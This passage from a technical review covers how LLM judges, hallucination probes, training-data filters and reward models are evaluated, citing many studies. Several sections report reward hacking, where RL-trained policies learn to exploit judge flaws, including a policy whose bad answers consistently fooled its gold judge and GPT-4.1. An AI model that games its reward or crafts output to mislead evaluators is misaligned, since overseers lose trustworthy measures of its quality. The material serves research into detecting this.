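| Answer length | 31.2% | 56.2% |
| Semantic entropy | 12.5% | 33.3% |

A researcher can also do this by accident. The standard code for BLEU returns zero if either text has fewer than four words, and most reference answers in these datasets have one or two. Fixing the label and its threshold before running the comparison prevents deliberate selection, but it doesn't prevent mistakes like this one.

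A judge has fewer settings to choose, but its verdicts still vary, so Ielanskyi and colleagues propose computing a signal's AUROC separately with labels from each of several judge variants, then averaging the results. Their variants combined Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models with two prompts and two temperatures.

With a single judge, the standard deviation of a signal's measured AUROC was as high as 0.04, which gives a 95% interval of about ±0.08. Many signals' AUROCs differ by less than that. Using four judges roughly halved the standard deviation, and using more than about ten reduced it little further. The extra judges were cheap because each verdict was two or three tokens long, and all the judging for the study cost about $40.

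The reduction comes partly from how they measured it. They drew judges at random, with replacement, from a pool of 14 judge runs, and the average of four independent draws always has half the standard deviation of one. The calculation therefore covers only the differences between judges in the pool. A mistake that all the judges make remains in the average, as it did in the panel of nine judges. Averaging AUROCs also doesn't undo the pull towards 0.5, which is already present in each judge's AUROC. Taking a majority vote on each answer first could reduce that pull, if the judges' errors differ enough.

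Another option is to choose tasks on which a program can check the answer. Ielanskyi and colleagues used coding problems with unit tests and COLLIE, a set of writing tasks whose rules a program can verify. On COLLIE they could compare the judges' rankings of the signals with the exact ranking, and most judges did poorly. With the usual prompt, a judge checks whether an answer means the same as the reference, but two texts can both follow the rules and have nothing else in common. Only the largest judges' rankings correlated with the exact one, and only when the prompt presented the reference as an example. A judge prompt that works for trivia questions can therefore fail on a task with many right answers.

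### Probes tested on judge labels

Probes need access to a model's internal states, so researchers usually test them on small open-weight models, but the judge can be any model. *HALP* (2026) trained probes on vision-language models, which answer questions about images, to predict a wrong answer before the model starts writing it. GPT-4 supplied the labels, and its labels matched the consensus of three experts on 97% of 200 sampled answers.

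The probe's AUROC varied widely by subject area. In the area with the most wrong answers (46.9%), it was 0.456, slightly worse than chance. In the other seven areas it ranged from 0.694 to 0.863.

A judge that is right 97% of the time can still distort such figures where wrong answers are rare, as in several of these areas. Suppose 70 of 1,000 answers are wrong and the judge errs on 3% of both the wrong and the right answers. It then marks about 68 wrong answers and 28 right ones as wrong, so 29% of the answers it marks as wrong are actually right. If the judge's mistakes are independent of the probe, even a perfect probe would have a measured AUROC of only about 0.85. Developers should therefore check how many of the answers the judge marks as wrong really are wrong, as well as how often it agrees with people overall.

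Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained more than 2,000 probes to test how well they work on data unlike their training data. The answers came from two 2024 models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. The researchers labelled the answers mainly with AlignScore, but also used GPT-5 as a judge that could give partial credit.

Because these labels are graded, the study uses the prediction-rejection ratio instead of AUROC. The calculation removes the answers with the highest error scores first and tracks the average correctness of those that remain. A ratio of 1 means the signal orders the answers as well as possible, 0 means it does no better than random, and a negative value means it does worse. These results are for one of the better probes on Llama's short answers. The researchers trained it on AlignScore labels and tested it with both kinds of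 label.

| Training data | AlignScore labels | GPT-5 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Nine other datasets | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Summaries only | 0.35 | 0.48 |

Sequence probability, which needs no training, scored 0.57 with AlignScore labels. The probe scored higher only when its training questions came from the same dataset as the test questions. The probe did worse on unfamiliar data with both sets of labels, but by different amounts. After training on summaries only, it kept 71% of its original score with GPT-5 labels and 56% with AlignScore labels.

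On short answers, training a probe on the judge's labels did little harm when the test labels came from a different method. On two of the datasets, a probe trained on GPT-5's labels scored 0.66 when tested with AlignScore, compared with 0.69 for a probe trained on AlignScore. When the training data came from other datasets, the GPT-5 probe scored slightly higher than the AlignScore probe, at 0.56 against 0.52. Most of what the probe learned from GPT-5's labels was therefore not specific to GPT-5.

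### Long answers

The result was very different on PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions whose reference answers average 37 words. Here each row shows a probe trained and tested on Llama's answers to these questions.

| Labels used for training | Tested with AlignScore | Tested with ROUGE-L | Tested with GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5 | −0.08 | −0.35 | 0.69 |

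A developer who used GPT-5's labels for both training and testing would conclude from the score of 0.69 that the probe works well. Tested against labels from AlignScore or ROUGE, the probe is worse than random. GPT-5 may correctly accept answers that AlignScore and ROUGE wrongly reject. Or the probe may have learned a feature of the text that makes GPT-5 more likely to label an answer correct but has little to do with correctness.

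AlignScore can't settle the question because, on this dataset, it gave low scores to answers that said only yes or no, even though such answers can be correct. The probe trained on AlignScore labels did about equally well with all three labels. This suggests that it learned something the labels share, but that could be a preference for fuller answers.

The study's human check was too small to show which label was better, and it didn't include PubMedQA. One of the researchers compared 50 pairs of answers from each of three other datasets. For each label, they computed the share of pairs it ordered the same way as the researcher, minus the share it ordered the opposite way.

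| Dataset | GPT-5 | AlignScore |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ (short answers) | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| XSum (one-sentence summaries) | 0.52 | 0.32 |

The GPT-5 and AlignScore labels both agreed with the human much less on the summaries. GPT-5 did better than AlignScore, but the 95% intervals are wide (0.30 to 0.74 for GPT-5 and 0.04 to 0.56 for AlignScore). A developer working with long answers therefore needs human labels for the same task before trusting a probe's score against either label.

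### When the judge is worse than the signal

The judges in these studies were mostly much larger than the models that gave the answers. A small judge may be less accurate than the signal it is supposed to test. *Grounding Probes* (2026) compared the two on RAGTruth, a dataset in which people marked the statements that a model's source documents didn't support. Qwen2.5 3B had an AUROC of 0.661 when prompted as a judge, while a probe on its internal states reached 0.879.

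The comparison shows that the model's internal states held information about unsupported statements that its verdicts didn't reflect. It doesn't show that prompting is always worse, because the probe had the advantage of training on labelled examples. Larger models improved the probe only slightly, to 0.894 with Qwen2.5 14B. If a developer had used the prompted 3B model as the reference standard, many of the probe's apparent errors would actually have been errors by the judge.

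## Testing filters for training data against a judge

Developers usually train a data filter on a judge's labels, so the filter can learn the judge's biases, as the PubMedQA probe may have done. But developers can also test a filter by training a language model on the text it keeps and measuring whether the model improves, which they can't do with a detector of wrong answers.

In the usual pipeline, an LLM judge grades a sample of documents, and a small classifier learns to predict the grades. The classifier then scores the whole corpus, which would cost far too much to judge directly, and the developer keeps the documents that score above a threshold. Comparing the classifier's predictions with the judge's grades on held-out documents shows how closely it matches the judge. The developer still has to train a model on the kept documents to find out whether filtering by those grades improves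 the training data.

### FineWeb-Edu

The pipeline became popular with FineWeb-Edu, which Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) describe in *The FineWeb Datasets*. They started from FineWeb, 15 trillion tokens of cleaned web text, and had Llama-3-70B grade 460,000 pages for educational value on a scale from 0 to 5. They prompted the judge to focus on grade-school and middle-school knowledge so that it wouldn't favour highly technical pages, such as research abstracts.

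A simple regression on the pages' embeddings was trained on 410,000 of the grades and, with a pass mark of 3, reached an F1 score of 82% on the other 50,000. F1 combines precision, the share of pages the classifier passed that the judge also passed, with recall, the share of pages the judge passed that the classifier also passed. If precision and recall were equal, the judge would have failed 18% of the pages the classifier passed.

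Keeping only pages that scored at least 3 reduced FineWeb to 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9% of the original. A threshold of 2 keeps 5.4 trillion, according to *GneissWeb* (2025). Held-out grades can't show which threshold is better, because the classifier may match the judge's grades equally well at both. Penedo and colleagues chose 3 as the best compromise between performance on knowledge and reasoning benchmarks and performance on other benchmarks. In their largest comparison, which used models with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 350 billion tokens, filtering raised accuracy from 33% to 37% on MMLU and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions.

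These benchmarks resemble the schoolwork that the judge's prompt describes, so one would expect the filter to help on them. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) applied the same filter to another web corpus and trained 1-billion-parameter models on the filtered data.

| Benchmark | Cleaned by rules only | With the FineWeb-Edu filter |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 30.3 | 34.3 |
| ARC, harder questions | 34.0 | 42.3 |
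| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 57.5 | 56.0 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 71.3 | 69.9 |
| Average of nine benchmarks | 51.6 | 54.2 |

The filter was worth using on average, but the model got slightly worse at common sense. A developer who tested only on exam questions would miss that.

### Checking the judge against people

FineWeb-Edu's published test uses Llama-3-70B's grades as the ground truth. *Judging Quality Across Languages* (Ali, Brack et al., 2025) added human grades to the same pipeline and extended it to 35 European languages. Fifteen annotators graded 511 English pages on the FineWeb-Edu scale, with three annotators per page. They needed a training session first because some people in a pilot had misunderstood the written instructions. At least two of the three agreed on 78.5% of pages.

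The researchers translated the pages into the other languages and ranked candidate judges by how well their grades correlated with the human grades. They picked Gemma 3 27B, Mistral 3.1 24B and Llama 3.3 70B, and trained small classifiers on each judge's grades. The best classifier reached a rank correlation of 0.74 with the human grades, averaged over the languages. On average, the classifiers did slightly better than the judges they learned from. This is possible because a classifier can smooth out a judge's random errors and its graded scores produce fewer ties.

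The 0.74 correlation probably overstates somewhat how well the classifiers rank ordinary web pages. The researchers chose about 100 pages for each grade from 0 to 4, while ordinary pages cluster near the bottom of the scale and are harder to put in order. On ordinary web text, the three judges' classifiers correlated above 0.87 with one another. If their errors were independent, two classifiers that each correlate at 0.74 with the human grades should correlate with each other at only about 0.55. Noise in the human grades and the different sample explain some of that gap, but shared errors probably do too.

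Gemma ranked pages best, but its grades tended to be about one point too high, so with a fixed pass mark of 3 it would keep far more text than the other two judges. Ali and colleagues therefore used percentiles instead. They kept a page only if all three classifiers placed it above a chosen percentile for its language, such as the 70th.

They then trained models with 2 billion parameters in 13 languages and compared the filter with FineWeb2's handwritten rules. At the 60th percentile, the filter kept 4.8% more text than the rules, and the final benchmark score, which is the probability the model gives the right answer, was 4.6% higher. At the 70th, it kept 15.8% less text, and the score was 7.2% higher. The two tests agree here, since classifiers that rank pages roughly as people do also selected better training text.

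### The filters of 2026

The pipeline has spread to many languages. For Hindi, *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026) describes a filter trained on 320,000 documents that Qwen2.5-32B graded for educational value and toxicity. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) uses the same judge to grade Portuguese text for the same two qualities. Any bias peculiar to Qwen2.5-32B could therefore end up in both corpora.

Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, covered more than 100 languages without collecting any new grades. They used a model to translate about 5 million pages into English, ran the FineWeb-Edu classifier on the translations, and trained a small network to predict those scores from the original pages. The FineWeb-Edu classifier was itself trained to predict Llama-3-70B's grades, so the network approximates those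 grades indirectly. They then trained language models on the top 10% of pages in each language and compared their average benchmark scores.

| Model | Cleaned by rules only | Copy of FineWeb-Edu | Strongest earlier filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens from scratch | 38.5 | 41.4 | 41.2 |
| 3 billion parameters, final 50 billion tokens | 44.0 | 45.0 | 45.1 |
| 8 billion parameters, final 63 billion tokens | 52.9 | 53.2 | 53.4 |

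Even a copy two steps removed from the judge was useful, though differences of a few tenths are too small to rank the filters. The gain nearly vanished for the largest model, but that model had already been trained on 9.5 trillion tokens, so the filtered text made up less than 1% of its training data.

For languages outside the top 100, suitable benchmarks are scarce, so Sabolčec and colleagues could compare the classifier only with three LLM judges. The correlations were positive in every language for one judge and in all but one language for each of the other two. This is weaker evidence, since a judge that handles a language poorly may still agree with the classifier if both respond to layout, numbers or borrowed words.

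Filters with a narrower purpose need a different standard for how well they copy the judge. Li, Zeller and colleagues wanted almost no unsuitable documents in their elementary-school corpus, so they accepted a filter that kept only 35% to 42% of the suitable ones. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) studies filters that remove unwanted knowledge. Its document classifier, trained on Claude Sonnet 4's labels, had an F1 of 0.94, but the paper also reports that filtering is highly sensitive to label errors. The researchers simulated those errors by flipping labels at random. A judge's systematic errors could do more harm because they would let the same kind of document through every time.

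Other developers object to the single grade itself. *propella-1* (2026) replaces it with 18 properties and provides more than three billion document annotations. A developer can choose a different combination of properties for each purpose, but still has to train models to find out which one works.

### When a better copy is not a better filter

In *QuRating*, Wettig, Gupta and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 compare pairs of texts on writing style, facts and trivia, educational value, and the expertise a reader needs. A small model trained on its verdicts predicted more than 93% of held-out ones correctly. They then used the small model's ratings to choose training text for models with 1.3 billion parameters. Choosing by educational value improved results on ten tasks by 1.8% on average over random selection, about as much as training for 50% more steps. Choosing by writing style produced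 the model that best predicted held-out text (the lowest perplexity), but it barely improved the task results, even though the small model had learned GPT-3.5's style verdicts well enough.

Agreement with people can mislead in the same way. For *DataComp-LM* (2024), three people labelled 499 web documents, and the researchers tested how well various filters separated the good ones from the bad. A prompted language model had an AUROC of about 0.82, while the best and worst of the simple fastText filters both had about 0.73. Yet the model trained on the prompted filter's selection scored about 28.5% on the benchmarks, compared with more than 31% for models trained on the selections of several fastText filters. Human labels, which have served as the truth until now, are therefore not the truth about how useful a document is for training. People can judge whether a page is well written or informative,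 but they can't easily see what a language model would learn from it.

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) offer a possible explanation in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*. They studied filters that learn, without a judge, to distinguish a high-quality reference set from ordinary web text. Such a filter gives high scores to pages that are much more typical of the reference set than of the web, so a page can score well without being typical of the reference set. In one experiment, they built a reference set large enough to train on directly. A model trained on it reached 50.1% accuracy, while one trained on the top 1% of web text, as ranked by a filter using the same reference set, reached 53.8%. They conclude that filtering helps mainly by removing bad text. If this is also true of filters trained on a judge's grades, learning to make fine distinctions between good pages may raise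 a filter's correlation with people's judgments without making it more useful.

A developer can also use training results earlier in the pipeline, to choose examples for training the filter. *MiniCPM4* (2025) hypothesizes that text which improves a language model is also good for teaching a classifier what to keep. Its candidate examples include pages with high judge grades, but it doesn't treat a high grade alone as sufficient evidence that a page is a good example.

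### Judging the trained models instead of the data

The judge can also enter at the other end. Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026), in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, tested four simple metrics for choosing the examples of instructions and answers that teach a model to follow requests:

- the length of the whole example
- the response ratio, which is the length of the answer divided by that of the prompt
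- the similarity in meaning between prompt and answer
- semantic density, which is higher when the answer uses rarer words

For each metric, they sorted the examples into low, middle and high groups with about the same number of tokens, and trained a separate model on each group. This took 48 runs across two base models (Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B) and two datasets (Natural Instructions and FLAN). At twelve points in each run, they measured perplexity on validation data and had Claude Sonnet 5 grade the model's answers to 100 validation questions on a scale of 1 to 10, without a reference answer.

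Perplexity usually separated the groups for every metric except length, but the judge's scores mostly overlapped. The response ratio did best overall. It had the widest gap in perplexity, and its high group was near the top of the judge's scores in all four combinations of model and dataset.

Further runs suggest that the response ratio explains some of the other metrics' success. On FLAN, the group with medium similarity between prompt and answer did better than the group with high similarity. The medium group also contained 49.2% of the examples with the highest response ratios, and it lost its advantage after the researchers removed them. Removing the examples with the highest similarity hardly changed the results for response ratio.

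The groups had the same number of total tokens but not of answer tokens. Based on the median lengths in Natural Instructions, answers made up about 6% of the high-ratio group and 0.6% of the others, so the high-ratio models were trained on roughly ten times as much answer text. The metric may therefore measure how much answer text fits into the token budget rather than how good each example is. If the perplexity is averaged over answer tokens, it also gives more weight to long answers, which the high-ratio models saw most in training.

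Necula and colleagues attribute the overlapping judge scores to the early stage of training, when the models may still have been too alike. But the test was also too small to detect modest differences. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the mean of 100 scores has a 95% interval of about ±0.5. All three groups for a metric answered the same questions, so a paired comparison could be more precise. Even so, if the differences between two groups' scores also have a standard deviation of 2.5, detecting a gap of 0.3 points would take about 545 questions by Kotawala's formula. Perplexity was measured on much larger validation sets, of about 308,000 and 23,900 examples, and it can reflect slight changes in probability that leave the printed answer the same.

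The results therefore don't show whether the judge was noisy or the models answered about equally well. Grading several hundred more answers from the saved models would help, and so would checking one-word answers against the dataset's own. The researchers could also have the judge grade the untrained base model, to see whether it detects what should be a large difference from the trained models.

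Every run also used the same random seed, a problem that more answers wouldn't solve. The narrow intervals around the perplexities don't show how much the results would change if training were repeated with another seed. The response ratio worked with two models and two datasets, which makes a fluke less likely, but smaller differences between the other metrics could easily be due to chance.

### How filtering magnifies a judge's taste

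A judge's small preference for one style shifts a score slightly when it compares two chatbots, but a filter that copies the preference changes what the next model is trained on. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. The FineWeb-Edu classifier's average score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and scores from two similar Nvidia classifiers rose by more than 0.4. Depending on the classifier, 5% to 7% of the pages scored 2 or less in their original form but passed a threshold of 3 after being rewritten.

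The next table shows how a small increase of 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 5, in the scores of pages in a favoured style affects a corpus. It assumes that the corpus has equal numbers of equally good pages in the plain and favoured styles, and that scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.

| Plain pages kept | Favoured pages kept | Favoured style's share of the kept pages |
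|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62% | 55% |
| 9% | 15% | 62% |
| 1% | 2.1% | 68% |

The style preference matters more when the threshold is stricter. If there were a billion pages in each style and the filter kept 9% of the plain ones, about FineWeb-Edu's rate, it would let in roughly 60 million extra pages just because of their style.

The rewriting may also have made some pages clearer, in which case part of the increase was deserved. To check the judge's grades, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had three people grade each of 100 original pages using the judge's instructions. The human grades averaged 0.77 points lower than those of Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers had picked pages whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary pages. Still, it suggests that the classifier's inflated scores come partly from the judge.

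Some evidence suggests that the FineWeb-Edu classifier does not simply favor encyclopedias. *It's All Training* (2026) used it to score 100 documents from each of six corpora. The highest score, 2.23, went to SYNTH, a corpus of synthetic text, rather than to the Wikipedia corpus. Since the classifier imitates a language model's grades, that result could reflect either better teaching material or a bias toward machine-written prose.

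Some pipelines already rewrite pages. *From Data to Device* (2026), which describes a small German model, uses a classifier trained on a judge's grades to find pages just short of high educational value, then rephrases them. A higher score afterwards doesn't by itself show that the pages have become more educational, since a change of style can also raise it.

Filtering also changes which subjects the corpus covers. Penedo and colleagues found that FineWeb-Edu had a larger share of pages on education and history than FineWeb, and a smaller share on business, entertainment and travel. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu was correspondingly better than the one trained on FineWeb at predicting Wikipedia, academic papers and program code, but worse at predicting Reddit posts and tweets in African American English. Asking the judge for school material was apparently enough to worsen results on the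 dialect, even though nobody asked it to mark the dialect down.

Much of the benefit may come from this change of subject matter. *Organize the Web* sorted pages into 24 topics and 24 formats, such as tutorials and academic writing. It then reproduced the FineWeb-Edu filter's mix of topics and formats without using the filter's scores to choose individual pages. The mix alone preserved up to 84% of the filter's gain, so judging individual pages added fairly little beyond favoring certain topics and formats.

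A developer can detect such shifts by comparing the corpus before and after each step, as *CuraWeb* (2026) does for topics. To control them, Wettig and colleagues set the proportions of topics and formats, then applied the filter separately within each combination. This raised the nine-benchmark average from 54.2 to 56.2. It also raised the HellaSwag score, which the filter alone had lowered, from 56.0 to 62.5. They had tuned the proportions for MMLU and HellaSwag, but six of the other seven benchmarks also improved, and the seven gained 1.6 points on average.

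## Testing reward models and small judges during training

A filter chooses among existing texts, but a language model trained by reinforcement learning, called the policy, writes new ones and learns from the scores they receive. If the reward model or small judge that supplies the reward overrates some kind of answer, the policy learns to write more of that kind. An error that affected one in a thousand answers in the developer's test data can then affect most of what the policy writes.

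### Why a test on fixed data is not enough

A common training method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), shows how this happens. The policy writes a group of answers, often eight, to each prompt. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation, and training strengthens answers in proportion to their advantage. If a pass/fail signal passes six of the eight answers, each pass has an advantage of about 0.5. If it passes only one, that answer has an advantage of about 2.5. So if the signal wrongly passes a worthless answer to a hard prompt and fails the other seven, that answer gets more than four times as much reinforcement as a pass on an easy prompt.

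In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested whether a developer can predict which of a judge's flaws a policy will exploit. They first fine-tuned a small policy to occasionally produce several kinds of worthless output that some judges accept, then trained it on mathematics problems with a judge's verdict as the only reward. For each kind of worthless output, they multiplied how often the policy produced it by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 main runs with exploitation, the policy first exploited the kind with the highest product.

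This product separated exploited flaws from the rest with an AUROC of 0.974, while the judge's accuracy on ordinary answers had an AUROC of 0.379, worse than chance. On hard problems, policies exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs, but exploited one with 93.3% accuracy in only one of three. No policy exploited a judge on easy problems. The researchers had planted the worthless outputs, and three control runs without them showed no exploitation within 300 training steps. The study is therefore better evidence of which flaw a policy will find first than of how often policies find one.

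### The gold reward model

To see when a policy starts exploiting a signal, a developer needs a second, better measurement that plays no part in the reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, introduced the usual design. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of people:

1. Choose a strong scorer and treat its scores as the truth. This is the gold scorer.
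2. Have it label pairs of answers, and train smaller reward models on those labels.
3. Train a policy using only a small reward model's score as the reward.
4. Score the policy's answers with both models at intervals and compare the two curves.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, which were used to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. When a policy was then trained to maximise a small model's score, that score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

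They described the gold score with a simple formula. Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's outputs have moved from those of the starting model. The gain in gold score is then

gain = *d*(α − β log *d*),

where α and β are constants fitted to the data. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at *d* = e^(α/β − 1). The gain is back to zero at e^(α/β), about 2.7 times as far out, where the policy is no better than when it started. Larger reward models had a smaller β, which moves the peak further out and makes it higher. A penalty on the KL divergence, a popular precaution, only had the effect of stopping training earlier.

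More labels help, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the design with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and small ones of 0.6 to 4 billion. The highest gold score rose roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of labelled pairs, so each tenfold increase in labels added a little less than the one before. However, the experiments selected and reweighted answers from a fixed model and did not train a policy.

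Gao and colleagues acknowledged that their design did not account for possible differences between the gold scores and what people want, or for errors that reward models might share. They also thought their policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that the formulas might fail for policies that could.

### Prompted judges in the gold role

Later studies replaced the gold reward model with a prompted judge. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences as the gold score and found that the same formula fitted well.

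*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used two prompted judges. GPT-4o-mini gave the reward by checking each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, graded the policy's answers to a separate set of medical questions against their criteria. Sonnet's score, used as the gold score, peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers climbed to 72%. In a second experiment, on science questions, the gold score fell about 22 points from its peak.

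A gap between the two judges' scores at one point in training is weak evidence of reward hacking, which means raising the reward without improving the target quality, because Claude may simply be stricter. But a judge that is too strict by a fixed amount lowers its scores equally throughout training, so this can't explain why one judge's scores start to fall while the other's rise. That pattern is therefore better evidence of reward hacking, though it isn't conclusive, because the gold judge's errors may change as the policy's style changes. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't rule this out.

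### Small judges trained on a gold judge's labels

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) applied the design to small judges in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. It scored answers to a wide range of user requests on a scale from 0 to 9. The researchers then used these scores to train Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters as judges.

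Some of the small judges learned to give the score directly. Others were trained in two stages to reason before scoring. They first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning and scores (distillation), then practised by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward the closer their score came to the gold judge's. Each judge's expected score, as described earlier, then served as the reward for training three policies, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, on about 117,000 new prompts. At this stage, the gold judge scored only the policies' answers to 1,000 test prompts.

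On fixed data, the fine-tuned judges without reasoning agreed closely with the gold judge, with the 14B judge reaching a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.878. But every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge ended in severe reward hacking. Most of these policies reached the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, while their scores from the gold judge rose and then fell. Larger judges raised the peak gold score and delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. Adding a KL penalty didn't prevent it either, at any of four strengths.

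In contrast, the gold scores of policies trained with the 4B and 8B reasoning judges rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps, then rose sharply and had not declined by the end of training. A developer who saw only these curves would conclude that reasoning had solved the problem.

The Llama policy trained with the 4B judge learned to write bad answers that misled the gold judge into giving them high scores. The researchers inspected 100 of its outputs, and all of them used the same strategy. The gold judge's prompt already contained a warning about answers written to manipulate the score, and several attempts to strengthen it failed.

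The same outputs also misled a judge that was not used in training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, this 8B policy scored 89.6%, compared with 50% for a baseline model and 85.2% for Gemini 2.5. It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts. Another Llama policy, trained with an 8B judge that compared pairs of answers, used a similar strategy and scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts. The benchmark differed from the training set-up in its judge, its prompts and its pairwise comparison of answers, but it still did not reveal that the policies were misleading the judge.

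### A good policy or a fooled judge

A high gold score can mean that the policy is good or that it has learned to exploit the gold judge's errors. A falling gold score is more informative because it shows at least that the gold judge disagrees with the reward model or small judge about the newer answers.

Correcting the gold judge's pass rate with human labels collected before training can make the estimate less accurate. Suppose the judge starts with the sensitivity of 0.9 and specificity of 0.7 from the 1,000-answer example. After training, only 20% of the policy's answers are good, and the bad ones are so misleading that specificity falls to 0.2. The judge now passes 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 82% of answers. The Rogan-Gladen formula with the old error rates adjusts this to (0.82 − 0.3) / 0.6 = 87%, which is further from the true 20%. The calibration set therefore has to be drawn from the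 trained policy's answers.

Liu and colleagues' other experiments suggest why the small judges were weak. They varied how the judges learned and checked whether the resulting policies reached high gold scores.

| Judge used for training | Agreement with gold judge | High gold scores? |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | No |
| 14B, no reasoning, with the gold judge's rubrics | 89.7 | No |
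| 4B, reasoning learned without distillation | 85.1 | No |
| 8B, reasoning learned without distillation | 86.0 | No |
| 8B, distilled, low effort (43 tokens) | 79.9 | No |
| 8B, distilled, medium effort (200 tokens) | 86.0 | Partly |
| 4B, distilled, high effort | 85.9 | Yes |
| 8B, distilled, high effort (982 tokens) | 89.3 | Yes |

Agreement with the gold judge on fixed data poorly predicted the results of training. Three judges had agreement scores of about 86, but one led to reward hacking, one to partial success and one to very high gold scores. The judge with the highest agreement, which had a rubric written by the gold judge for each prompt, still led to reward hacking.

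The successful judges had all learned from the gold judge's long reasoning, which Liu and colleagues conclude is essential for high gold scores. But at least some of those scores came from fooling the gold judge, so the distilled judges may have learned its weaknesses along with its criteria. If so, a policy that learned to fool the small judge would also have fooled the gold judge. Judges trained without the gold judge's reasoning had different weaknesses, so policies trained against them fooled those judges but not the gold judge. Shared errors were also the problem with classifier B, but here training pushes the policy to exploit them.

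The experiment doesn't prove that explanation. GPT-4.1 was fooled even though it supplied no reasoning for the small judges, so some of these weaknesses may be common to many judges. Distillation alone also wasn't enough, because the gold judge's scores still fell for policies trained with a distilled 1.7B judge, though less than for those trained with a non-reasoning judge of the same size. A more direct test would be to distil the small judge from a different model and check whether its policies still fool gpt-oss-120b.

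Such experiments require a lot of compute. Training one policy with a reasoning judge for 1,200 steps took about 120 hours on 64 A100 chips, half of which only ran the judge. That is about 7,680 chip-hours, not counting the compute used to train the judge. Pairwise judging took roughly six times as long on the same hardware.

### Tied rewards

A signal can also fail in training by giving too many answers the same reward. If all eight answers in a GRPO group score 0.8, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves that when a reward combines a judge's score with a test of whether the answer works, a judge that gives every answer in a group the same score adds nothing to the test's ranking.

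Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured tied rewards in two ways in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*. The tie rate is the share of pairs within a group that have equal rewards, and the uniformity rate is the share of groups in which all rewards are equal. A group with six rewards of 0.8, one of 0.6 and one of 0 has 15 tied pairs out of 28, or 54%, but it isn't uniform, so the policy can still learn from it.

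One study trained two small policies on medical and science questions. The judge, either Qwen2.5-3B or GPT-OSS-20B, checked each answer against a list of criteria and gave each criterion either a true/false verdict or a rating from 0 to 10. Ratings had a lower tie rate than true/false verdicts in all eight combinations of policy, judge and subject. They also led to a better policy in 10 of 16 comparisons, including seven of the eight with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge.

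GPT-OSS-20B's ratings produced better policies even though they were less accurate than its true/false verdicts in all four of its settings, measured against the combined verdicts of three stronger models. The two accuracy figures aren't quite comparable, because a rating loses a tenth of a point of accuracy for each step it is away from the reference, while a true/false verdict is either right or wrong.

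Tie rates don't reliably predict the result of training either. When GPT-OSS-20B gave verdicts without any explanation, the share of uniform groups for one policy on medical questions rose from 6.2% to 38.8%. That policy's test scores barely changed (0.262 and 0.323, compared with 0.261 and 0.321). A high tie rate is a reason to look at the reward more closely, but finding out whether the ties matter requires training a policy.

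The test scores in this study came from GPT-OSS-120B, the model that Liu and colleagues' policies learned to fool. It is also in the same family as GPT-OSS-20B, the judge that ratings worked best with. Repeating the final grading with an unrelated judge would show whether the advantage of ratings depends on the two models being related.

### Judges from other families

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) used a panel of judges from three companies, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, as the reference standard. Each panel member agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with one another in comparable studies. At each checkpoint, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected.

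With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. Using the stronger GPT-OSS-120B greatly reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. The share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

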